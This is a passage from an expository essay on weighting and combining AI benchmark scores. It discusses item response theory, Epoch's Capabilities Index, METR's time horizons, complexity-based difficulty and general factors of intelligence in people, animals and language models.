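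The principle of indifference works well for dice because a die has six faces of the same shape, and this physical symmetry picks out the list of possibilities. Calculation, language and movement have no such symmetry. Probabilities can also be checked by counting. Someone who isn't sure how to divide up the colours of books can go to a library and count them. A builder whose weights represent how often a mind will meet each kind of task can count tasks in much the same way, and the count for movement will be the same whether or not walking and grasping have separate columns. But counting can't check weights that represent how much each domain matters.

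## Measuring ability by the difficulty of the tasks passed

Item response theory, like Nash averaging, can draw weights from a table of results. Test makers in education use this family of models to estimate test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of the items (the questions or tasks) at the same time. AI researchers have borrowed it, partly because it can compare systems that took different tests.

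When everyone takes the same items, such a model gives no extra credit for passing harder ones. The reason also explains where the model's weights come from.

### From a table of answers to a scale

The data are a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The simplest model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b* on the same scale:

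chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each item, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

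Someone whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes it about 88% of the time if its discrimination is 2, and about 62% of the time if its discrimination is 0.5.

The abilities and item parameters are both unknown at the start, so the analyst looks for the values that make the observed table most probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, do this in alternating steps. They hold the item parameters fixed and find the best abilities, then hold the abilities fixed and find the best item parameters, and repeat until the values stop changing. In each round they also fix the zero point and unit of the scale, because shifting or stretching all the values together doesn't change any predicted probability. The procedure may stop at values that aren't the best overall.

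### What the estimate depends on

Suppose the item parameters are known, and take a single test-taker. Write *x* = 1 for each item passed and *x* = 0 for each item failed. The logarithm of the probability of the whole row of answers is

θ × Σ a·x − Σ a·b·x − Σ ln(1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

where each sum runs over all the items. The middle term contains the difficulties of the items passed, but it doesn't contain θ, so it can't affect which θ makes the row most probable. The last term doesn't contain the answers. The answers therefore influence the estimate only through Σ a·x in the first term, which is the sum of the discriminations of the items passed. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the likelihood equation:

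sum of *a* over the items passed = sum over all items of *a* × the chance of passing at θ

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of θ for everyone who took these items, so a person with a larger sum on the left gets a higher estimate. In the Rasch model every *a* is 1, so the left-hand side is the number of correct answers.

In this example, two test-takers, X and Y, take the same three items.

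| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 | pass | fail |
| Second | 1 | 1 | pass | fail |
| Third | 2 | −1 | fail | pass |
| Sum of discriminations passed | | | 1.5 | 2 |

Solving the equation gives ability estimates of −0.74 for X and −0.23 for Y. Y ranks higher, although it passed fewer items and the one it passed was the easiest. If all three items had a difficulty of 0, the estimates would be −0.19 for X and 0.19 for Y, so difficulty affects both estimates but can't change their order. The Rasch model would rank X first because it passed two items and Y passed one. Jo and Wilson similarly point out that two AI systems with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations.

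If two people pass the same number of items on a shared test, the one who passed a harder item must also have failed an easier one, so the result is less unfair to that person than it seems. Under the Rasch model, if one item has difficulty 0 and another has difficulty 2, passing only the hard one is about a seventh (e⁻²) as likely as passing only the easy one, at every level of ability. So when someone passes only one of the two, which one they passed gives no information about their ability.

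### When difficulty does matter

Difficulty matters when test-takers answer different items. If one passes half of a set of items with difficulty 0 and another passes half of a set with difficulty 3, their Rasch ability estimates are 0 and 3, even though their average accuracy is the same.

Two test-takers who tried entirely different sets of items can be compared only if other test-takers' results connect the sets. If no one has tried items from both, the analyst can raise all the difficulties in one set, and the abilities of everyone who took it, by the same amount and fit the table of results exactly as well. A third test-taker who does well on the first set and badly on the second shows that the second is harder. The comparison assumes that what is harder for the others is also harder for these two.

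### How discrimination sets the weights of domains

In the two-parameter model, an item's discrimination is a weight that comes from the population that took the test, not from anyone's choice. An item gets a high discrimination if the test-takers who pass it also tend to do well on the other items. If most of the other items are about calculation, the ability that best explains the results will be mainly skill at calculation, and a movement item will get a low discrimination unless people who calculate well also move well.

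Principal components analysis, a simpler relative of the two-parameter model, shows roughly how large the effect is. It weights the items so that their sum varies as much as possible across test-takers. Suppose a test has 80 calculation items and 20 movement items, all equally hard, with correlations of 0.5 between items in the same domain and 0.2 between items in different ones. A movement item then gets half the weight of a calculation item, so the movement items make up 20% of the test but get only 11% of the total weight.

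Giving movement items half weight is enough to reverse a ranking. If mind A passes 60 calculation items and 4 movement items, while B passes 50 and 18, B leads by 68 to 64 on correct answers, but A leads by 62 to 59 on the weighted score. If the builder had written 20 calculation items and 80 movement items, the calculation items would have had half weight instead. So the domain with the most items gains from both their number and their higher discrimination.

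The weights also depend on who takes the test. If everybody in a population is equally bad at movement, the movement items can't track ability, and the fit will give them almost no weight. If a few capable robots join, the same items may become highly discriminating. Balduzzi and colleagues' weights similarly depended on the list of agents.

Using discrimination to shorten a test of one skill may still be reasonable, since an item that correlates poorly with the others may well be a bad item. In a test of several domains, though, low discrimination may mean only that the item tests something the other items don't.

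### Few and unusual test-takers

A school board can calibrate an item on thousands of pupils. Takayama and Shimizu point out that AI researchers may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models, and far more items than models, so their estimates of the item parameters can be much less precise. Asking a model the same question again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a test-taker. Related models may also make the same mistakes, although the calculation of the margins of error assumes that they don't. When Takayama and Shimizu combined records of one multiple-choice benchmark from two leaderboards that administered it differently, they found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two.

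In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models mark pupils' answers to science questions. They treated each pupil's answer as an item, and a model passed it by giving the same mark as an expert. They left out discrimination because it would have added another parameter for every answer. To see how stable the results were, they split the data in two and fitted each half separately. The models' abilities correlated at above 0.99 when the answers were split, but the answers' difficulties correlated at only 0.79 when the models were split.

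Cong and colleagues found that models with similar overall performance differed substantially in how fast their accuracy fell as the answers got harder to mark. Which of two such models ranks higher depends on how many hard items the test has. These results also conflict with the basic Rasch model, which assumes that two test-takers of equal ability are equally likely to pass any given item.

Even when difficulty is estimated from thousands of models, it may not match what people find difficult. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to leaderboard results for between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each of six datasets. The estimated difficulties predicted reasonably well which items would be hard for newer models left out of the fit, but they were mostly only weakly related to human measures of difficulty. In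 one set of mathematics problems, items with more reasoning steps were harder for the models (a correlation of 0.49), while in another the correlation was −0.08. School grade and expert ratings matched the estimated difficulties little better.

A score meant to place people and machines on one scale needs a single order of difficulty, and no such order exists if items that are easy for people are hard for machines. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses this problem when it adds human results to AI benchmarks by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. This probably describes the data better, but ranking people against machines then requires weighting the four abilities.

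Jo and Wilson make the more basic objection that item response models treat a test-taker's errors as random once its ability is taken into account, whereas an AI system's errors can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the format of the answer or the settings of the software. If a benchmark uses a format that suits one system, the extra passes inflate its estimated ability, and adding more items in the same format won't correct the estimate. I think this is a stronger reason for caution than the shortage of models, which will partly ease with time.

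### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known score of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They apply the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items, so the formula predicts the fraction of a benchmark that a model gets right:

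expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Their table had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about four in five cells were empty. The method is most useful for sparse tables like this one. Old benchmarks are so easy that they don't separate new models, and new benchmarks are so hard that they don't separate old ones, but enough models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks to connect the oldest models to the newest.

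The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra, then the highest-scoring model, at 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5. That gap can be interpreted only through the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, if one model has an expected score of 50%, a model 17 points higher has an expected score of about 80%.

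Epoch AI's *Overview*, which counts 41 benchmarks in the index, says that models score higher "if they perform better on harder benchmarks". This is correct when comparing models that took different benchmarks. Harder benchmarks also best separate the strongest models, because those models all get nearly full marks on the easy ones. But the index doesn't add a bonus for difficulty, and a benchmark's slope matters more than the quoted explanation suggests.

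Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 extra points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the two are equally noisy, then for a model with a capability near 145.4, scoring one percentage point above expectation on ARC-AGI offsets scoring 2.6 points below expectation on WeirdML. This ratio comes from how past models performed, not from a judgment by Epoch that visual puzzles matter 2.6 times as much as programming.

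The fitting method also changes the weights. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. It follows from the derivative that a benchmark's influence on a model's estimate is proportional to its slope times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the expected score. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 98%, a benchmark near the model's level has roughly thirteen times the influence of an equally steep one the model has almost mastered. Difficulty therefore does affect the ranking under least squares, even on shared benchmarks. Epoch's current version is Bayesian and treats results as less noisy near 0% and 100%, which roughly cancels this effect. The estimate is then close to a weighted sum again, with noisier benchmarks counting for less.

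The index fails the splitting test. Ho and colleagues concede that splitting a benchmark into two parts of similar difficulty approximately doubles its weight. They suggest using results on individual questions instead, so that splitting would make no difference. But a benchmark's influence would then grow with its number of questions. Among the datasets that Kordi and colleagues used, a broad test of academic knowledge has 12,032 questions and a set of reasoning problems based on short stories has 756. An index built from individual questions would give the first about sixteen times the weight of the second, unless their questions differed in discrimination.

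The index's coverage matters at least as much. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists five clusters of benchmarks in the index: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a system carries out a series of actions), knowledge and writing. These don't include walking or grasping, so B's 10 bits in movement would add nothing to its score. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain.

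Ho and colleagues used a single number for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it can't fully capture what a model can do. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the model's capability and the benchmark's two parameters explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. The fit was poor in some places, which they took as weak evidence that companies were specialising, some in code and others in images. They also suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

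Epoch AI publishes margins of error for its scores. In the table behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99, with a range of 151.54 to 158.38. That range is about a third as wide as the distance between the two anchor models. It covers uncertainty about the model's position given these benchmarks and a single scale, but not how the score would change with a different list of benchmarks.

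### Human working time as difficulty

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, avoids estimating difficulty from AI results by using the time a skilled person needs for each task. Ho and colleagues describe the measure, from a 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues, as the length of the tasks that a system completes at a given rate of success. METR fits a curve of the same shape as before to each system:

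chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human needs to complete the task, and *h* is the system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. So log *t* serves as the difficulty and log *h* as the ability. A system with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes, because the horizon is measured in human working time.

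The unit is much easier to understand than a point on Epoch's scale. It also doesn't change when another AI system joins the table. But the slope now belongs to the system instead of the item, so the curves of two systems can cross. Suppose P has a horizon of four hours and Q one of five, and that P's chance of success falls quickly with length while Q's falls slowly. If halving the length of a task is enough to raise P's success rate from 50% to 80%, while Q needs a task a quarter as long, their 80% horizons are 2 hours and 1.25 hours. Q is ahead on one measure and P on the other. (The figures are invented.)

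The choice of tasks also determines how much each domain counts toward the horizon. Ho and colleagues note that Kwa and colleagues estimated it on software-related tasks, so it measures how well a system handles longer programming work and is little guide to longer work in a kitchen. Human time is also not a neutral measure of difficulty. For example, multiplying a thousand pairs of long numbers takes a person days because people calculate slowly.

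In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predict the logarithm of METR's horizon fairly well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. One coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was worse than no predictor at all, although METR's tasks are also about software. The agreement between the capability estimates and the horizon is encouraging, but newer models tend to score higher on both, and any two quantities that rise over time will correlate.

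### Difficulty without a population

If no system passes an item, the ordinary fit can only place the item's difficulty above every system's ability, because the answers don't determine how far above it is. A test for systems stronger than today's therefore needs difficulty estimates from another source.

Difficulty can be calculated from the item itself. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado did this in 1998 with the C-test, in which the test-taker continues a series of letters. A short computer program generates each series, and the item's difficulty comes from the simplest program that could have produced it. Programs count as simpler if they are short and run quickly. A longer program makes a question harder, whereas in Legg and Hutter's measure it reduces the question's weight.

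The C-test also excludes ambiguous items. The series a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if the rule is one a, two b's, three c's and so on, or with d, if the rule is one a and then every later letter twice. The programs for these rules are about equally short, so the test rejects the item. A longer series would rule out one of them.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo replaces the simple computer with a language model, so that a pattern can draw on general knowledge. One series consists of the first letters of the chemical elements: H, H, L, B, B, C, N and so on. The "program" is now a hint in English, such as "chemical elements", which gets the reference model to continue the series correctly. The difficulty in bits has two parts:

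difficulty = −log₂ (probability that the reference model gives to the hint, having seen the series) + log₂ (number of tokens it produces in working out the answer)

Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. If the model can continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without a hint, the first part is zero. The test searches for the hint that gives the lowest figure, so a better search might lower the figure.

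A second language model composed 151 series from a grid of target patterns, which combined zero to three facts with up to seven transformations, such as reversing a list or interleaving it with another. Of these, 107 passed a check that the rule produced the same series every time it was run. Of the 107, 71 had no rival continuation of similar complexity, and the main reference model, Qwen3-14B, could solve 51 of those with a hint. Twelve language models, from a very small open one to GPT-5.6 Sol, then attempted each of the 51 items three times. To pass, a model had to give the next five terms without an error.

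The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so models failed more often on items with higher calculated difficulty. That is impressive for a measure calculated from a much weaker model than the best of the twelve. However, the full formula barely improved on its hint term alone, which gave −0.78. The improbability of the letters or words shown, without any hint, gave −0.68. Some of the correlation may therefore arise simply because unusual series are harder to continue.

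Each model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate crosses 50%. For the ten models that also appear in Epoch's index, the two scores had a correlation of 0.76. With so few models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.94, so this is modest evidence that the scores measure something similar. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate fell to one third at 190 bits. The hardest item was at 380 bits, so the test could measure stronger systems, though it has few items above 190 bits.

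Difficulty measured without a population still depends on the choice of reference machine. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-14B, could solve only 32 items with hints, and their measured difficulties were usually higher. The order of the test-takers also changed with the reference model. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell to a third at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94. With Phi-4, the figures were 97 and 125. Part of this reversal may be due to the items, because each reference model certifies its own set. But Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are similar in size, and both are defensible choices.

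The reference models also learned from human writing, so patterns that are common in that writing are easy for them. Hernández-Orallo chose such models to make the difficulties meaningful to people, and admits that the items are in English and lean heavily on Western culture. A list of English monarchs takes these models fewer bits than the same kind of list would for a small kingdom with few written records.

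The test measures only the ability to find the pattern in a series and continue it. Test-takers never have to choose which evidence to collect, act on a guess and deal with the consequences, or persuade anyone. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, where a game's difficulty would be the difficulty of its winning solution.

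## Whether correlated abilities make the weights unimportant

Minds A and B swapped places when the weight of movement rose from 1 to 1.2, because A is far better at calculation and B is far better at movement. Such pairs are rarer in a population where those who calculate well usually move well too. A builder who can't justify one set of weights over another might therefore hope that the choice hardly matters, since whoever does well under one set will do well under the others. For human test scores, a theorem and more than a century of data partly support that hope.

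### How closely two totals agree

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the theorem in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables when there is no dependent variable* (1938). *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) summarises it: under common conditions, almost any two weighted totals of the same variables correlate highly.

A simple case shows why. Suppose there are *m* tests, every pair of them correlates at *r*, and the scores on each have a variance of 1. The total of any *k* of these tests has a variance of

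k + k(k − 1)r

The first term comes from the tests taken singly and the second from what each pair has in common. The second term grows roughly with the square of *k*, so in a long battery the common part swamps the rest, and any other total of tests from the battery contains the same common part. The same kind of sum for two totals gives

correlation of a total of k tests with the total of all m = √[ k(1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ ( m(1 + (k − 1)r) ) ]

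correlation of two totals of k tests with no test in common = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Dropping five of ten tests is a drastic change of weights, since it sets five of them to zero. The percentages below are the share of randomly chosen pairs of test-takers who change order as a result, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between tests | All ten against five of them | Pairs that change order | Five against the other five | Pairs that change order |
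|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 9% | 0.83 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 5% | 0.95 | 10% |

Human mental tests are close to the middle row. A builder could drop half the tests in such a battery and still rank about nine in ten pairs the same way.

Most disputes about weights are milder than that. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, gives an approximate formula for how closely a weighted total follows an equal-weight one. It uses *v*, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and α, a standard measure of how well the tests in a set agree:

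squared correlation ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + v²(1 − α))

If someone draws weights uniformly between zero and twice their average, v² is about a third. For ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, α is 0.91, and the weighted total correlates at 0.985 with the equally weighted total. For three such tests, α is only 0.75 and the correlation is 0.96, so the choice of weights matters more for a score with three domains than for one with ten.

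Rozeboom wanted to restrain enthusiasm for equal weights. He mainly criticized a theorem that Howard Wainer published in 1976 about predicting an outcome from several uncorrelated variables. Wainer's weights average 0.5, and the square of each weight is the share of the outcome's variance that its variable explains. These shares average more than a quarter and can't add up to more than 1, so the theorem applies to at most three variables.

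The formula describes weights picked at random, but a builder may choose weights that favour one kind of test over another, and these can change the ranking much more. Suppose that five of the ten tests are about calculation and five about movement, with correlations of 0.8 within each kind and 0.2 between them. The average correlation is 0.47, close to the human figure. A total of three calculation tests and two movement tests correlates at 0.97 with the total of all ten. A total of the five calculation tests correlates with it at only 0.79, and about a fifth of all pairs change order. People who disagree about how much domains matter are usually proposing weights that favour one kind of test.

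Correlation between abilities makes the weights matter less, but it also makes it harder to say how much each domain influences the total. If two tests each have a variance of 1, correlate at 0.5 and count equally, their total has a variance of 3. Each test supplies 1, and the overlap between them supplies the other 1. The scores give no basis for assigning that overlap to either test. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's own contribution to the variance of a total is unambiguous only if the components don't correlate.

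### The positive manifold in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the pattern, known as the positive manifold, as robust across test batteries, populations and cultures. The first principal component (the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between people) typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between human tests as 0.45 to 0.50.

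These correlations alone don't show that a general ability exists, because more than one set of factors fits the same table of correlations. Suppose there are two verbal tests and two spatial ones. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the factor affects it. Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation between the tests.

| Tests | General factor | Verbal-against-spatial factor | Verbal factor | Spatial factor |
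|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both verbal tests | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Both spatial tests | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The first two columns of figures imply a correlation of 0.45 between the verbal tests (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3) and of 0.27 between a verbal and a spatial test. The last two columns imply the same correlations but contain no general factor. Analysts call converting one description into the other a rotation, and no amount of data on these four tests would distinguish between them.

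In 1938 Louis Thurstone used rotation to describe intelligence as a handful of primary abilities, such as verbal comprehension, number and spatial skill. But these abilities correlated with one another, so a general factor, *g*, reappeared one level above them. Most psychologists have settled on a hierarchy that contains both *g* and more specific abilities. John Carroll's 1993 version, based on a reanalysis of several hundred datasets, has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

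In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested whether *g* depends on the choice of tests by comparing three batteries that different psychologists had built and the same adults had taken. According to Krakauer, the *g* factors from different batteries correlated at more than 0.95. This is the best human evidence that a test builder's choices have little effect on the result. But the statistical model removes measurement error from the factors it estimates, so people's actual totals on two batteries agree less closely. All three batteries also consisted of mental tests, so the finding doesn't extend to a list that includes walking and grasping.

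### Gardner's separate intelligences

In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences in place of a single one: language, logic and mathematics, space, music, bodily movement, understanding other people and understanding oneself. He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other natural things.

Gardner didn't get his list from factor analysis. He judged each candidate against eight criteria:

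- Brain damage can destroy it or spare it separately.
- Prodigies and savants have it to an exceptional degree without being exceptional at everything.
- It has core operations of its own, such as telling musical pitches apart.
- It develops along its own path from novice to expert.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- People can express it in symbols, such as musical notation.
- Laboratory experiments support treating it as separate.
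- Test scores support treating it as separate.

Only the last of these is about correlations between people, and the others are compatible with a positive manifold. Similarly, surgeons can remove a kidney without touching the heart, even though people with healthy hearts tend to have healthy kidneys.

In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the correlations by giving 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding others mostly had substantial loadings on a common factor. Some of the tests of movement, music and self-knowledge had much weaker loadings. Visser and her colleagues concluded that the more purely cognitive intelligences aren't independent of *g*.

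Gardner replied that they had used the wrong kind of test. He argued that standard tests rely on language and logic for nearly every question, whatever they are supposed to measure, and that this itself produces correlations. He wanted assessments that test each intelligence directly, such as learning a new dance or settling a quarrel. The objection has some force against a written test of social skill. But it is also a prediction that correlations will shrink under better tests, and it doesn't count against the positive manifold until someone builds those tests and finds low correlations.

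Abilities that correlated weakly, such as movement, matter more for a composite score than the dispute over the word "intelligence". If the domains are only language, logic and space, the choice of weights matters fairly little when scoring people, but adding movement or music brings back much of the difficulty of choosing them.

### Correlation without a common cause

It is tempting to treat *g* as a thing in the head that makes people good at tests, like the power of an engine. Krakauer distinguishes this causal claim from the statistical one, which says only that a single component summarises the scores well. Several models produce the statistical pattern without any single cause. The oldest, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, is also the easiest to follow. With invented numbers it works like this:

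1. A mind has 1,000 small processes. People differ in how good each process is, and being good at one has no connection with being good at another.
2. Each test draws on a random half of the processes, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 500 work.
3. Any two tests therefore have about 250 processes in common.
4. If each process contributes one unit of variance, each score has a variance of 500, of which the two tests share 250. They correlate at 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5.

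With ten such tests, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 55%, of the variance, which is well within the range found in humans. Yet only about one process in a thousand contributes to all ten tests, and improving those processes would barely change anybody's score.

Other models produce the same pattern in different ways. In the mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues (2006), abilities start out unrelated in childhood, but growth in one helps others grow. For example, a bigger vocabulary helps a child follow an explanation in mathematics. In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016), which is closer to Thomson's, different tests use overlapping sets of general processes, such as control of attention, and a weakness in one process can lower a person's scores on many tests.

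Someone building a score only to rank people from a familiar population needn't choose between these models, because the totals correlate in all of them. The choice matters when minds change or new kinds of mind appear. If one cause were behind every score, improving it would raise them all. Under Thomson's model, improving the 500 processes behind a calculation test would raise the score on a second test half as much if that test used half of those processes, and not at all if it used none. We would have no particular reason to expect the human correlations in a machine made of different processes.

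### Other animals

Positive correlations between tests also appear in other animals. Krakauer cites evidence for *g* in mice, and Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the subject in 2017 and judged the recent studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence.

They also warned that a general factor in animals, especially primates, needs further checks before researchers interpret it as general intelligence. An animal that is hungry, bold or calm around the experimenter may do better on every task without being more intelligent. Researchers disagree even about well-studied species such as chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues found no single general factor in chimpanzees in 2010, but Hopkins and colleagues reported one in 2014.

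Abilities can correlate among individuals of one species or across species, and the two are easy to confuse. Even if individual mice that do well at mazes also do well at other tasks, that doesn't help anyone weight domains when comparing a mouse with an octopus, because the octopus doesn't belong to the population in which those abilities correlate.

### General factors in AI benchmarks

Scores on different tests correlate even more strongly among language models than among people. Ilić and Gignac took results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face and kept 591 after removing near-copies. Across 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, every correlation was positive and the average was 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. If all the correlations were 0.73, the total of any six tests would correlate at 0.99 with the total of all 12.

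Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, so their scores contained little of the random error that lowers correlations. The average correlation among the six tests with the fewest questions was 0.63. None of the 12 tests was spatial. Ilić and Gignac also left out questions on which success didn't go with a higher score on the rest of the same test. That is normal practice when building a test of one skill, but it removes some of the items least likely to correlate with the others. They had planned a model with four broad abilities under the general factor, as in people, but it failed, and the model that fitted had only one extra factor, for knowledge and reading.

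Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues (2023) had found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* treats this conflict as a sign that researchers haven't met the conditions for factor analysis, including a set of tests broad enough to cover most of what matters.

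Model size is an obvious candidate for a common cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in language models largely reflects their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The average rank correlation among 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the scores that size alone would predict. Size therefore explains some of the correlation among tasks, and what remains is about as strong as the correlation among human abilities.

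Kearns's other piece of evidence is weaker. With a standard factor model, he found one factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. With his own model, which accounts for size, he found two large factors that explained 41% and 36%. But his model also transforms the scores to allow for the way they flatten out near 0% and 100%. When he applied the transformation and left size out, the two factors explained 41% and 37%. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

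Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that a single dimension doesn't explain. In the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on the benchmarks that dominated it. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, had positive weights on tests of working independently, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the lowest was OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI filled in missing scores with estimates from similar results, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

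Epoch AI then asks whether the general dimension is "deep" or "contingent". In the deep case, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. It regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. If the contingent case is right, the correlations depend on what companies choose to pay for, and a company that stopped paying to improve mathematics would produce a model more like B than A.

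Krakauer thinks this divergence has already begun. He grouped models by release date and ran a principal components analysis on each group's scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear.

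The last figure is weak evidence because that group contains only four models. Four sets of scores can yield at most three components, however many benchmarks there are, so even unrelated scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance, and probably much more. Krakauer says that he couldn't run his usual significance test on this group, and the test never supported a second factor in the groups where he could. The fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, each with seven models and five benchmarks, is better evidence that models were becoming less alike, though seven is still very few.

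He also reports that after he subtracts the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24, and he interprets this as trade-offs between skills. But the five benchmarks load almost equally on the first component, so removing it forces what remains of each model's scores to add up to nearly zero. The remaining correlations must then average about −1/4 whether or not there are trade-offs. The negative average is therefore not evidence for them, though the pattern of which pairs stay positive may be informative.

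Some of the published correlations also need careful reading. Krakauer gives 0.42 as the lowest correlation among eight benchmarks, but his chart of a partly different set of six shows 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, but its description of the method swaps the last two figures.

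### Near-equals and unlike minds

A correlation depends on which models are compared, and much of the agreement between AI benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In a table that runs from GPT-2 to the models of 2025, the old models score lowest on nearly every benchmark. Krakauer estimated this effect by removing the trend over time from five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so the common factor was weaker but still large.

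People usually want a composite score to compare this month's leading models, rather than to confirm that a 2025 model beats one from 2019. Epoch AI expects benchmark results to differ more in these close comparisons. The order of two people is also less stable when their scores are close. If ten tests correlate at 0.5 and one person leads another by a full standard deviation on the total, the chance that a total of only five of the tests reverses their order is about 1%. The chance is 12% if the lead is half a standard deviation, and 41% if it is a tenth. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* concludes that rankings stay almost constant when the weights change, which is a fair description of the list as a whole but a poor guide to whether two neighbours on it will keep their order.

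A high correlation also doesn't determine which of two measured minds ranks higher. If calculation and movement correlated at 0.8 among minds in general, a pair like A and B would be unusual, but their order would still depend on the weight of calculation relative to movement.

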